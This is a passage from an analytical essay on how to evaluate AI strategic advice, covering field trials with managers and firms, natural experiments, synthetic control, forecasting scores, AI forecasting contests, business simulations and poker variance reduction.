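The estimate behind "no clear average effect" is also imprecise. Even with 640 businesses and four rounds of follow-up surveys, the 95% confidence interval in the draft ran from −0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations. Applied to the control group's monthly profits, that range runs from 7% lower to 17% higher. The trial also doesn't compare the AI with a human adviser. Only one participant mentioned the business guide when describing changes to their business, so the control group had little real help.

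Start-ups gained much more in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), a trial with 515 fast-growing firms. All of them received credits for AI models and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. The treated firms also learned how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. They found 44% more uses for it, mostly in product development and strategy, were 18% more likely to acquire paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. A few big successes can pull up a group's average revenue, so the revenue figure deserves more caution than the others. The trial tested advice about using AI, and that advice may have come from people.

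### Giving managers an AI strategist

*Beyond Black Boxes* (*Strategy Science*, 2026) tested AI help on a strategy problem. Researchers asked 976 managers, recruited online, to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan alone and then revised it. About a third revised without help, a third used the general-purpose model GPT-4o, and a third used a simplified version of Aristotle, a system in which several AI agents guide the user through building and questioning a causal theory. Both AI groups saw the same chat window, labelled "Aristotle", so expectations couldn't explain a difference between them.

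Two experts rated each plan from one to five without knowing which group it came from. Plans improved between drafts by 0.26 points more when managers used GPT-4o than when they worked alone, while Aristotle made no measurable difference. Yet Aristotle users' own estimates of the chance of success rose by 3.3 percentage points more than those of managers without AI. For GPT-4o users, the difference was 1.7 points.

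The effects again differed between users. Among the 184 managers with at least ten years' experience, Aristotle raised the experts' ratings of their plans by 0.42 points. Among the 113 people with doctorates, it raised their estimates of success by 8.4 percentage points without improving their plans. According to the paper's abstract, experienced managers improved "without confidence inflation", but in the paper's results their confidence rose by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale (*p* = 0.012).

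The benefit for experienced managers is worth following up, but the evidence for it is weak. The analysis of these two groups covers eight outcomes for each of two AI systems, which makes 32 estimates. Even if AI had no effect on anyone, one or two of them should pass the 5% threshold by chance, and the improvement in experts' ratings passed it only narrowly (p = 0.046). Nobody built any of the start-ups, so the trial measured how good the plans looked to experts.

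A second trial in the same research programme will eventually have a real outcome. *Theory-Based Acquisition Strategies* (2025), a public trial registry entry, describes a plan to give at least 400 experienced managers in biotechnology and medical technology an hour to judge a real acquisition by the drug company Biogen. About 100 of them will use web search alone, 120 will also have ChatGPT, and 180 will have Aristotle. Each manager will decide whether to go ahead, name a maximum price and estimate the chance that the deal will pay off. The researchers will calculate Brier scores for these estimates against seven objectives that the board set for the deal, judged 36 months after it closed on 14 November 2025.

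That result can't be available before the last quarter of 2028. The registry entry, last updated on 6 May 2026, lists the trial as "in development" and includes no results. It gives 30 November 2026 as the scheduled end of the managers' sessions.

Committing in advance to a distant real outcome is unusual and admirable, but this outcome can't show which group judges acquisitions better, because all 400 managers judge the same deal. Suppose the managers with AI put its chance of success at 70% on average, and the others put it at 60%. If the deal succeeds, a 70% forecast scores 0.09 and a 60% forecast scores 0.16 (lower is better), so AI looks helpful. If it fails, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, so AI looks harmful. Either way, the result shows which group was more optimistic about one deal. *Beyond Black Boxes* found that AI makes managers more optimistic, so the trial may well favour AI if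 the Biogen deal happens to succeed.

Spreading the managers across 100 past deals, four to a deal, would give 100 outcomes instead of one. Mirzayev, Testoni and Vanneste did something similar with AI systems in place of managers, asking them to evaluate anonymised announcements of 109 acquisitions between US public companies. Only a system of several interacting agents could tell good deals from bad. The half it preferred gained a total of $571 million in market value when the deals were announced, after allowing for general market movements, and the other half lost $1,273 million. The system could therefore anticipate how investors would react, but these figures don't measure whether investors were right about the deals.

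### Mergers, bombing and other accidental experiments

In *Winning by Losing* (2018), Ulrike Malmendier, Enrico Moretti and Florian Peters studied takeover contests in which two or more companies bid for the same target and any of them could plausibly have won. The losing bidder shows roughly what would have happened to the winner without the merger. Winners' and losers' share prices had moved closely together for three years before the contest, but over the three years after it, the losers outperformed the winners by 24%.

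Price reactions on announcement day didn't reveal this underperformance. This is a problem for any test that grades acquisition advice by announcement returns, including Mirzayev and colleagues' study and the secondary, short-run measure in the Biogen trial.

The finding applies to contested takeovers, where the winner is often the bidder willing to overpay. If the appliance maker is the only bidder for its Polish competitor, it may do better. The comparison also treats the losing bidder as unaffected by the merger, although it often has to compete with the merged company afterwards.

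A similar accident occurred during the Vietnam War. The US military collected answers to 169 questions about security and living conditions in South Vietnamese hamlets. A computer combined the answers into a score and rounded it to a letter grade, which influenced where planes dropped bombs. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets whose scores were just above or below a rounding threshold. These hamlets were almost identical, but those rounded down were more likely to be bombed. Bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government.

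Dell and Querubin also compared places on either side of the boundary between a military region where the US Army relied on overwhelming firepower and one where the Marines put more effort into winning over civilians. Insurgent attacks were more common on the Army's side, and attitudes towards the Americans were worse. This would be good evidence for an adviser who had argued for the Marines' approach, and such evidence is rare in the study of war. The comparison works because commanders repeated the same choice in hundreds of places. It doesn't show whether the United States should have fought in Vietnam at all.

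Some accidental experiments involve advice itself. Bloom and colleagues describe Michela Giorcelli's study of Italian firms that applied for management training trips to the United States in the 1950s, under the Marshall Plan. Firms that got the training performed better over the next fifteen years than applicants that didn't get it. Few trials have followed firms for that long.

### A counterfactual for a single country

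Brexit happened once, and no single country is a good comparison for Britain. Synthetic control builds a comparison from several imperfect ones. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate the economic cost of terrorism in the Basque Country. For Brexit, the analyst looks for a weighted average of other countries' economies, perhaps 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third, that closely tracked Britain's before the 2016 referendum. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 100%. The path of this average after the vote is an estimate of how Britain's economy would have done if it had voted to remain.

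Benjamin Born and colleagues (2019) used the method in *The Costs of Economic Nationalism* and found that the vote had reduced British output by between 1.7% and 2.5% by the end of 2018. Evaluators can grade advice against such an estimate. In May 2016, the British Treasury had forecast that a vote to leave would make output 3.6% lower after two years, or 6% lower in a more severe scenario. If Born and colleagues are right, the Treasury correctly predicted a loss but overestimated its size.

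The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing else would have moved Britain away from its synthetic version. A boom or banking crisis confined to Britain in 2017 would be counted as an effect of the vote. To judge how likely such gaps are to arise by chance, analysts pretend that each comparison country held the referendum and measure how far it diverges from its own synthetic version. With 23 comparison countries, the strongest possible result is that Britain diverged the most of all 24, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

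Nor can a figure for output settle whether leaving was good advice, since people also voted on other things, such as immigration policy.

### Predicting the long run from the short run

Even a perfect trial of market-entry advice would take five years to produce final results. In *The Surrogate Index*, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) propose shortening the wait by using several early results together to predict the long-run outcome. The analyst first uses older cases with known final outcomes to estimate *h*(*s*), the average long-run outcome *Y* among cases with early results *s*. The analyst then computes *h*(*s*) for every participant in the new trial and compares the two groups' averages.

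Suppose that among past entrants to Brazil, firms whose products were in at least 500 shops after six months later succeeded 70% of the time, and the rest 40%. In a new trial, 60% of the firms advised by an AI reach 500 shops in six months, as do 40% of those advised by people. The predicted success rates are 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 40% = 58% for the AI's clients and 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52% for the people's clients. The AI's advice seems to raise the success rate by six percentage points, and the firms have this estimate after six months.

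The calculation assumes surrogacy, which means that the advice affects the long-run outcome only through the early results. If the AI fills the shops by recommending prices too low to cover costs, its clients with 500 shops may succeed only 55% of the time. The true success rate across all its clients is then 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 40% = 49%, and the AI is worse than the human advisers. The link between early and late results must also be the same in the old cases as in the new trial, which is doubtful if the old cases all come from human strategists and the AI recommends things they never tried.

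Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. Employment over the first year and a half was enough to predict the programme's effect on employment over nine years, and the prediction was statistically more precise than an estimate from the actual nine-year outcomes. They could check this because those outcomes were already known. The merger contests provide a similar check for acquisitions, where the obvious early measure, the market's reaction, did not predict the long-run results. Someone has to wait for long-run results at least once before anyone can trust a surrogate for strategic advice, and long follow-ups like those in India and Mexico would provide that evidence.

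### Decisions that trials can't reach

All these methods assume that advice to one firm does not affect the others. Suppose an AI tells a shop to cut its prices, and the shop takes €10,000 of sales from a rival across the street that is in the control group. The trial will show a €20,000 gap between the two shops, even though the client gained only €10,000 in sales and their combined sales did not change.

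Advice can also stop working once many firms follow it. For example, the Brazilian market might offer €300 million in profit, shared equally among entrants that each pay €20 million to enter. If ten firms enter during a trial, each earns 30 − 20 = €10 million and the advice looks good. If the adviser then becomes popular and twenty firms enter, each loses €5 million. Researchers can detect both problems by randomising whole towns or countries instead of single firms, but this leaves far fewer independent cases.

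AI models also change faster than researchers can publish. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4, which was several generations old when the journal version appeared in 2026. The trial is still good evidence about how entrepreneurs choose among suggestions, since that may change slowly, but it is poor evidence about the quality of current AI advice.

The largest decisions are too rare to provide a sample to randomise. A development bank could let an AI write the briefings for a random half of its thousand small-business loans and learn a good deal within a few years. A government deciding whether to go to war could, in principle, draw lots for which of two teams briefs the cabinet first. But no government would let the draw settle the decision, and it would face so few wars that even after a century the two teams' records would be almost indistinguishable.

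## Forecasting records as evidence of strategic judgment

A cabinet that goes to war once in a generation learns little from the result about which of its advisers to trust. But it could ask them a hundred questions about foreign affairs every year and compare their answers with what happens. Strategic advice depends on forecasts like these. An adviser who recommends that a company enter the Brazilian market presumably expects the currency to hold its value and local rivals not to start a price war.

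Forecasts are easier to grade than decisions. An adviser can make hundreds of them in the time a firm takes to make one large commitment. A well-written forecasting question, such as whether the Brazilian currency will be below a stated rate on 31 December, has an answer that nobody can dispute. Grading the forecast doesn't require knowing what would have happened under a different decision.

### Scoring a probability

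Suppose an adviser answers ten questions about Brazil, giving five events an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance. Four of the first five events happen, and one of the second five does. The adviser is perfectly calibrated, because the events in each group happened as often as forecast.

If an adviser forecasts ten events at either 80% or 20% and is on the right side of 50% for eight of them, eight forecasts miss by 0.2 and two miss by 0.8. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is then (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A bolder adviser who said 100% instead of 80% and 0% instead of 20% would have eight perfect forecasts and two complete misses, for a score of 0.20. Both advisers separated likely from unlikely events equally well, but the second scored worse because of overconfidence.

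Statisticians can separate these two parts of the score:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on the questions. Half of the ten events happened, so uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones, and is (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.09 for both advisers. The first adviser has no calibration error and scores 0 + 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The second has a calibration error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and scores 0.04 + 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.20.

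The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so advisers get the lowest (best) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An adviser who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30. If the client instead graded by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the expected score would be 0.42 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the adviser would do better to exaggerate.

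For rare disasters, the logarithmic score may be a better choice. It is also proper, and it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If a catastrophe happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.81 for someone who gave it 10%. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3.

Forecasting records are still noisy. Suppose every question is a coin flip. One forecaster knows this and always says 50%, while another is always ten percentage points off, saying 40% or 60%. The second scores only 0.01 worse on average, while the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. Telling them apart by the 5% and 80% standards used earlier takes about 620 questions. A forecasting contest can ask that many in a year or two, though it has to choose questions that resolve quickly.

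### Forecasts for ten years or more

The appliance maker cares about what Brazil will be like in five or ten years, and usable forecasts that far ahead are much harder to find. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for evidence on the accuracy of past long-range forecasts and concluded that we can learn very little from old forecasting exercises.

Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the evaluators' sources had no figures for exactly that year. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time had claimed to be 50% sure or 90% sure.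 There was rarely a simple method to compare the forecasts with, so a good record might only show that someone had predicted the obvious. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because as far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises had ever checked the results. A consultant's description of Brazil as "an attractive long-term opportunity" has most of the same faults.

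The psychologist Philip Tetlock's work avoids many of these problems. In the study behind his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists gave probabilities for political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. They struggled to do better than specialists from other fields or simple extrapolation from past frequencies. They did beat chance, although people often summarise the study as showing that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts.

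Tetlock also asked a few questions about the more distant future. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored the answers after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers left out implausible candidates such as Iceland, and they counted as experts those who said they had worked professionally on the topic.

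The 25-year results were as follows:

| Forecasters | Average probability when the event happened | Average probability when it didn't | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 72% | 9% | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 52% | 13% | 0.08 |
| Borders, experts | 37% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 41% | 14% | 0.15 |

Someone who predicted no change anywhere would have scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons and 0.23 on borders, so both groups had some foresight even at 25 years. Expertise helped a good deal on nuclear weapons but not at all on borders.

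*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later commentary by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, measured how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing at random would score 50%. For nuclear weapons, the experts' score hardly fell as the forecasts reached further ahead, from 98% at five years to 97% at 25, while the other forecasters' fell from 93% to 89%. For borders, both groups dropped from about 86% to 75%. The commentary credits a plausible explanation to the political scientist Daniel Treisman: a country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build a bomb, and an expert can check for both, but borders change for many different local reasons. Market entries and mergers look more like border changes to the people who must predict them, since each can fail in its own way.

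The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only three countries on the list openly became nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. All three did so within ten years of the 1997 forecasts, so the 10-year and 25-year outcomes are the same for that group. The outcomes differ only for the 1988 group, which had four experts, and only because of North Korea's test. The reported significance level (*p* < 0.001) comes from treating 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases, although someone who is right about Pakistan at ten years will usually be right about it at 25. The experts did know something that others didn't, but the study is weaker evidence that they could forecast 25 years ahead than its title suggests.

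Forecasting records also come from a single run of history. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others at 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody can know whether the true risk was 5% a year or practically zero. At 5% a year, the world still had a 28% chance of getting through the 25 years unharmed.

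### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

Language models haven't existed long enough to have a 25-year record, or even a ten-year one. When predicting events a few months ahead, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people.

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, open to people and machines. It has about fifty questions a season, such as who will win an election in Nepal (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI came third. A leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) showed one AI in first place on 20 August, during the summer Cup, with people second and third. When that Cup ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reported that no AI had won before.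 De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

Winning a contest with fifty questions and hundreds of entrants takes luck as well as skill, so exact rank near the top is weaker evidence of skill than general level of performance. Rankings also depend on who counts as a competitor. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd in the spring Cup against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, in the bottom half of that group.

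Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points per question, after winning by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The summer lead is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result is consistent with a modest lead for either side but rules out a gap close to that of a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best, losing by 12 points.

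These contests cover short horizons. All 297 scored questions in the spring round resolved between January and May 2026, according to Metaculus, and the summer round also lasted only a few months. Planning a factory in Brazil requires forecasts that cover five years. Tetlock's results suggest that, as forecasts look further ahead, skill declines slowly on some topics and quickly on others, and nobody has yet tested whether it declines at the same rate for an AI as for a person.

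People also dispute what these scores measure. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. *The copier line* reports that on benchmark questions where forecasters could see a market price, 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price itself and none demonstrably beat it. An AI can therefore score well on such questions by staying close to the market price. It can't do this when forecasting how a Brazilian rival will respond to a new factory, because no market prices that.

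### The Kickstarter tournament

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) tested AI on something closer to a business decision. On Kickstarter, entrepreneurs ask the public to pay in advance for products they hope to make. The researchers picked 30 American technology projects that were still collecting money and asked people and AI models which would raise the most. All the projects started after the models' training ended, so no model could have read about them.

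The models, managers and investors all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far. Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per model, and the projects were ranked by their number of wins. The researchers pooled the choices of 346 managers, who judged three pairs each, into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training also ranked all 30 projects on camera, without computers.

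The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between each ranking and the money raised. A perfect ordering scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, and most versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The best investor scored 0.45, the managers 0.19 and the worst investor 0.04. Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 67% for the best investor in the detailed results, although the paper's introduction gives the investor's figure as roughly 60%.

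The 870 comparisons make the test look larger than it is, because there were only 30 outcomes. A standard approximation converts a correlation ρ to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)),

which varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√(*n* − 3). For 30 projects, that is 0.19. A correlation of 0.74 gives *z* = 0.95, with a 95% range from 0.57 to 1.33. Converted back, the range for Gemini's correlation is 0.52 to 0.87. The range for the best investor is 0.11 to 0.70.

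The ranges overlap, but a direct comparison is more precise because everyone ranked the same projects. Csaszar and colleagues resampled the 30 projects 10,000 times and found *p* = 0.001 for Gemini's lead over the managers and *p* = 0.063 for its lead over the best investor. The second result is not significant at the usual 5% level. If Gemini's true lead over the best investor is as large as the measured one, a test with about 70 projects would have an 80% chance of detecting it at that level.

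Gemini was also the best of 19 models, so some of its lead may be luck. The researchers repeated the test with 26 new projects, and Gemini scored 0.63 while the strongest version of GPT-5 scored 0.69. This is good evidence that the models have real skill, but no people took part in the second test.

An investor would care more about finding the big winners than about the whole ranking, and the managers did surprisingly well at this. Their top five projects raised 85% as much as the five that raised the most. The figure was more than 83% for several models, but only 50% for the best investor. But this measure depends almost entirely on two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner. Together they raised 78% of the money in the true top five, so anyone who picked both scored at least 78%.

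The forecasts date from 31 October to 2 November 2025, and the campaigns closed between 1 and 29 November, so the longest horizon was four weeks. Every campaign had already been running for at least two weeks by the time of the forecasts, so some of the money had already come in. The human forecasters were managers recruited online and three people from one business school. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows who the world's best strategic evaluator is. They show that some models are better than typical managers at picking popular products from short descriptions, which is useful to a firm sorting through hundreds of proposals.

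### Why a good forecaster may give bad advice

An adviser to the appliance maker has to forecast its profits both if it enters Brazil and if it stays at home. Once the firm has chosen, one of these forecasts can never be checked.

Suppose an adviser assesses 100 possible market entries for various clients, giving 50 of them a 70% chance of success and the other 50 a 20% chance. The clients go ahead with the first 50, and 35 succeed, so the adviser looks perfectly calibrated. But suppose each rejected entry actually had a 60% chance. With the Brazilian payoffs, each would have been worth €20 million on average, against €10 million for staying at home. The advice would then have cost the clients €500 million on average, but the record wouldn't show the error because the rejected entries were never tried. Decision markets can expose such mistakes only if clients sometimes choose the option that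 looks worse.

The forecasts that do resolve can also mislead. Boards may enter a market only after hearing privately that a large retailer will stock their products. Those entries will often succeed, and an adviser who has noticed this will forecast them accurately. But the forecasts would be a poor guide for a firm without such a retailer.

A more accurate forecast can lead to worse advice, even when the adviser knows all the options. The appliance maker should enter Brazil if the chance of success is above 46.7%, the point at which entry is worth as much as staying at home. An adviser who says 90% when the true chance is 60% gives the right advice, but the error adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score, while one who says 45% when the true chance is 50% gives the wrong advice and adds only 0.0025. Over many decisions, better forecasts should lead to better choices, but a small lead in a forecasting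 contest may be no use to a client whose decisions aren't close.

The political scientist Paul Poast raised a related objection to Tetlock's work, which Tetlock and colleagues recount in their commentary. A minister gains little from hearing that Iran has a 30% chance of openly becoming a nuclear power, and needs to know how that chance would change if the United States eased its sanctions or threatened to attack. Someone can also foresee a danger and still recommend the wrong response to it. The commentary mentions John Maynard Keynes, whose 1919 book on the Versailles peace treaty many people admire for anticipating German resentment and another war. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that many critics of the treaty may later have supported appeasing Hitler.

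Forecasting contests also supply the questions. The models in the Kickstarter tournament ranked 30 ventures that people had already invented, so the tournament couldn't show whether the models would generate a new option, such as licensing the brand in Brazil.

A forecast can also change what happens. The nuclear experts gave Iran a 52% chance of openly becoming a nuclear power within 25 years, and it hadn't done so by 2022. Perhaps they were too pessimistic, or perhaps warnings like theirs encouraged the sanctions that held Iran back, but their score is the same either way. An adviser who warns the appliance maker about a price war faces the same problem, because the firm may respond by signing long contracts with retailers that make the price war pointless.

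A client can learn more from a bad forecasting record than from a good one. A consultant whose forecasts of Brazilian inflation or Brazilian retailers' plans are no more accurate than past averages probably shouldn't advise a firm on entering Brazil. But even an accurate forecaster may lack good ideas or misjudge the option the firm turns down.

### Replaying history

Researchers could avoid the long wait for outcomes by testing AI on the past. They could train a model only on text written before 1988, ask it the questions that Tetlock's first group answered, and score its 25-year forecasts immediately. They could also ask it thousands of other questions, more than any human panel would have the patience to answer.

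The main danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the model. Csaszar and colleagues avoided it by using campaigns that hadn't finished. Leakage is hard to prevent with historical questions. An archive may show a web page's original date even if someone edited the page years later, and a scanned book from 1985 may have a preface from 2005. Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1988 doesn't remove what it has learned about later events.

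A little leakage is enough to invalidate the test. A model with no skill gets 50% of yes-or-no questions right by guessing. If it has seen the answers to a fifth of the questions, it will get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% right, the same as the good adviser in the earlier examples. Removing names and dates helps with obscure cases, such as a small company's takeover bid, but much less with famous ones, because any model that has read about the Cuban missile crisis will recognise it without the names.

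The questions can leak information too. Someone writing a test today is more likely to ask about Kosovo's secession, which happened, than about secessions that didn't happen and that nobody remembers. A model could therefore do well by assuming that any event it is asked about probably took place. Researchers can reduce this problem by using questions that people wrote at the time, like Tetlock's, but few good collections exist.

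A model trained only on old text would also differ from the one a client wants to use. It would have far less text to learn from, especially with a cutoff before the internet, so a poor result might reflect that shortage. A good result would be encouraging, but the client would still have to assume that the newer model has the same skill. Thousands of questions about 1988 to 2013 would also provide far fewer independent tests, because they all cover the same history, including the end of the Cold War and the financial crisis.

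Even a replay without leakage can grade only forecasts of what actually happened. Suppose a model trained on text up to 1964 advises the United States not to send combat troops to Vietnam. Historians can check whether it correctly forecast the length of the war and the number of deaths. But because the United States did send troops, there is no record of what would have happened if it hadn't.

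## Business simulations and strategy games

Anyone can reload a saved computer game and play it differently, which is impossible with real decisions such as sending American combat troops to Vietnam in the 1960s. If the appliance maker had a good simulation of the Brazilian market, an analyst could save the position just before the decision, play it forward with a new factory, then reload it and play it forward without one. The analyst could repeat both runs as many times as they liked.

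### Replaying a decision

If entry succeeds 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, its results have a standard deviation of about €37 million. The average of 1,000 simulated entries would be within about €2.3 million of the expected value 95% of the time.

Simulating both options with the same random events makes the comparison more precise. If the results of entering and of staying at home each have variance σ² and a correlation of *r*, the difference between them has variance 2σ²(1 − *r*). When the random events in each run are independent, *r* is zero. If the same recession and currency crisis hit both runs, and *r* rises to 0.9, the variance falls to a tenth and the analyst needs only a tenth as many runs for the same precision. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) uses a version of this idea in a simulated software company. Separate random number generators control different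 parts of the business, so a change in prices doesn't alter which new customer groups the firm's market research turns up.

*Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated marketplace that can save the state of the market, the AI agent's files and everything the agent has seen so far. Researchers can then hand the same half-finished business to another model, or let the first model continue after a different decision. This is close to an ideal test of a single piece of advice, because only the advice changes.

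In a business simulation, the counterfactual comes from the simulator's rules. A thousand runs show precisely what a new factory does in a simulated Brazil. If the designer underestimated how far local rivals would cut their prices, all thousand runs contain the same mistake, and more runs won't reduce it.

### Taking luck out of the score

Bridge players can compare results from the same cards without a computer. In a duplicate team match, two tables play the same deal, and each team has one pair sitting North–South at one table and another sitting East–West at the other. If a team's North–South pair scores 620 points with a strong hand and the opposing pair scores 650 with the same cards at the other table, the team loses 30 points on the deal, even though 620 looks like a good score. The luck of the deal cancels out because both teams have held the same cards. Some luck remains, such as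 when a player happens to guess correctly where a missing king is.

Poker is harder to equalise, partly because good players randomise their own choices. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a match in which four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. The professionals won by more than nine big blinds (a standard forced bet) per 100 hands, a huge margin by professional standards, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. The AIVAT method gets more information out of each hand by subtracting the luck in events whose odds the analyst knows.

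A made-up game shows how it works. A player whose strategy we know gets a good card or a bad card with equal probability. We estimate that a good card is worth 6 chips on average and a bad one −4, so before the deal a hand is worth 1 chip. With a good card, the player flips a coin to choose between betting, worth 8 chips, and checking (staying in without a bet), worth 4. In one hand, the player gets a good card, bets and wins 10 chips. AIVAT goes through the random steps:

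1. The deal raised the value of the hand from 1 to 6, so subtract 5.
2. The coin flip raised it from 6 to 8, so subtract 2.
3. The adjusted result is 10 − 5 − 2 = 3 chips.

The rest of the variation comes from the opponent, and AIVAT doesn't correct for it because nobody knows the odds of the opponent's choices. If the opponent's replies are equally likely to leave the player 2 chips above or below each estimate, the raw results range from −6 to 10, with a standard deviation of 5.6 chips. The adjusted results are either 3 or −1, with a standard deviation of 2. Both average 1 chip, but the adjusted results reach the same precision with about an eighth as many hands.

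The adjustment doesn't favour either player, because each correction averages zero. The correction for the deal, for example, subtracts 5 chips in half of all hands and adds 5 in the other half. The corrections average zero even if the estimates are poor, although poor estimates remove less of the luck. The full method also averages the result over all the hands the player might have had, weighted by how likely each one is given the player's moves. It can do this because the opponent can't see the player's cards and so would have acted the same way whatever they were.

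In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, Burch and colleagues cut the standard deviation per hand from 26.0 chips to 8.1, which reduces the number of hands needed to about a tenth. The gain can be larger with a better source of estimates. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, treats 5,000 adjusted hands as equivalent to about 150,000 ordinary ones.

The correction can even reverse the apparent result. The poker program Pluribus lost chips overall in its match against professionals, but AIVAT showed that it was superhuman. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) confirm this conclusion, then use the same hands to show how an analyst could cheat. By choosing the estimates after seeing the results, they made Pluribus and all 13 professionals appear to win by enormous margins, which is impossible when one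 player's gain is another's loss. With other estimates, they could make any given player appear to have won or lost. Analysts therefore have to fix their estimates before they see the data.

Nobody knows such odds for Brazil, and an analyst who could choose the chance of a currency collapse afterwards could excuse any failed adviser.

### What game-playing AI has shown

AI has beaten the best human players at games with some of the features that make strategy hard. In Go, an early move may not matter until a hundred moves later. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016. Stratego adds hidden information, because neither player can see which enemy piece is which. DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of strong human experts in 2022, and in 2025 Ataraxos, a system trained for only a few thousand dollars, decisively beat the game's most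 decorated human player.

Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them, is more like politics. In 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 games in an online league, negotiating in ordinary English. Its play was strong but not superhuman, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

These systems show that AI can succeed at some tasks that involve hidden information and long plans, but they are weaker evidence about how well AI can advise a firm. Allen and McDonald point out that the champions at chess, Go and StarCraft II needed millions of games with clear results to learn from, and a firm can't repeat a decision such as entering Brazil that many times. Language models, by contrast, can attempt a strategic problem they have never practised.

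A Go program can be superhuman in ordinary games and still lose repeatedly to an opponent who knows its weakness. In 2022, researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by luring it into a kind of encirclement that it misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 in 2023. A business rival or an enemy general also has a reason to look for such weaknesses, so an AI adviser's average results may overstate how well it would do against an opponent who had studied it.

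### The battery simulation

Allen and McDonald tested 34 language models on Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy and that none of the models had been trained for. The player manages a battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, an old technology brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new one, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget between the two technologies.

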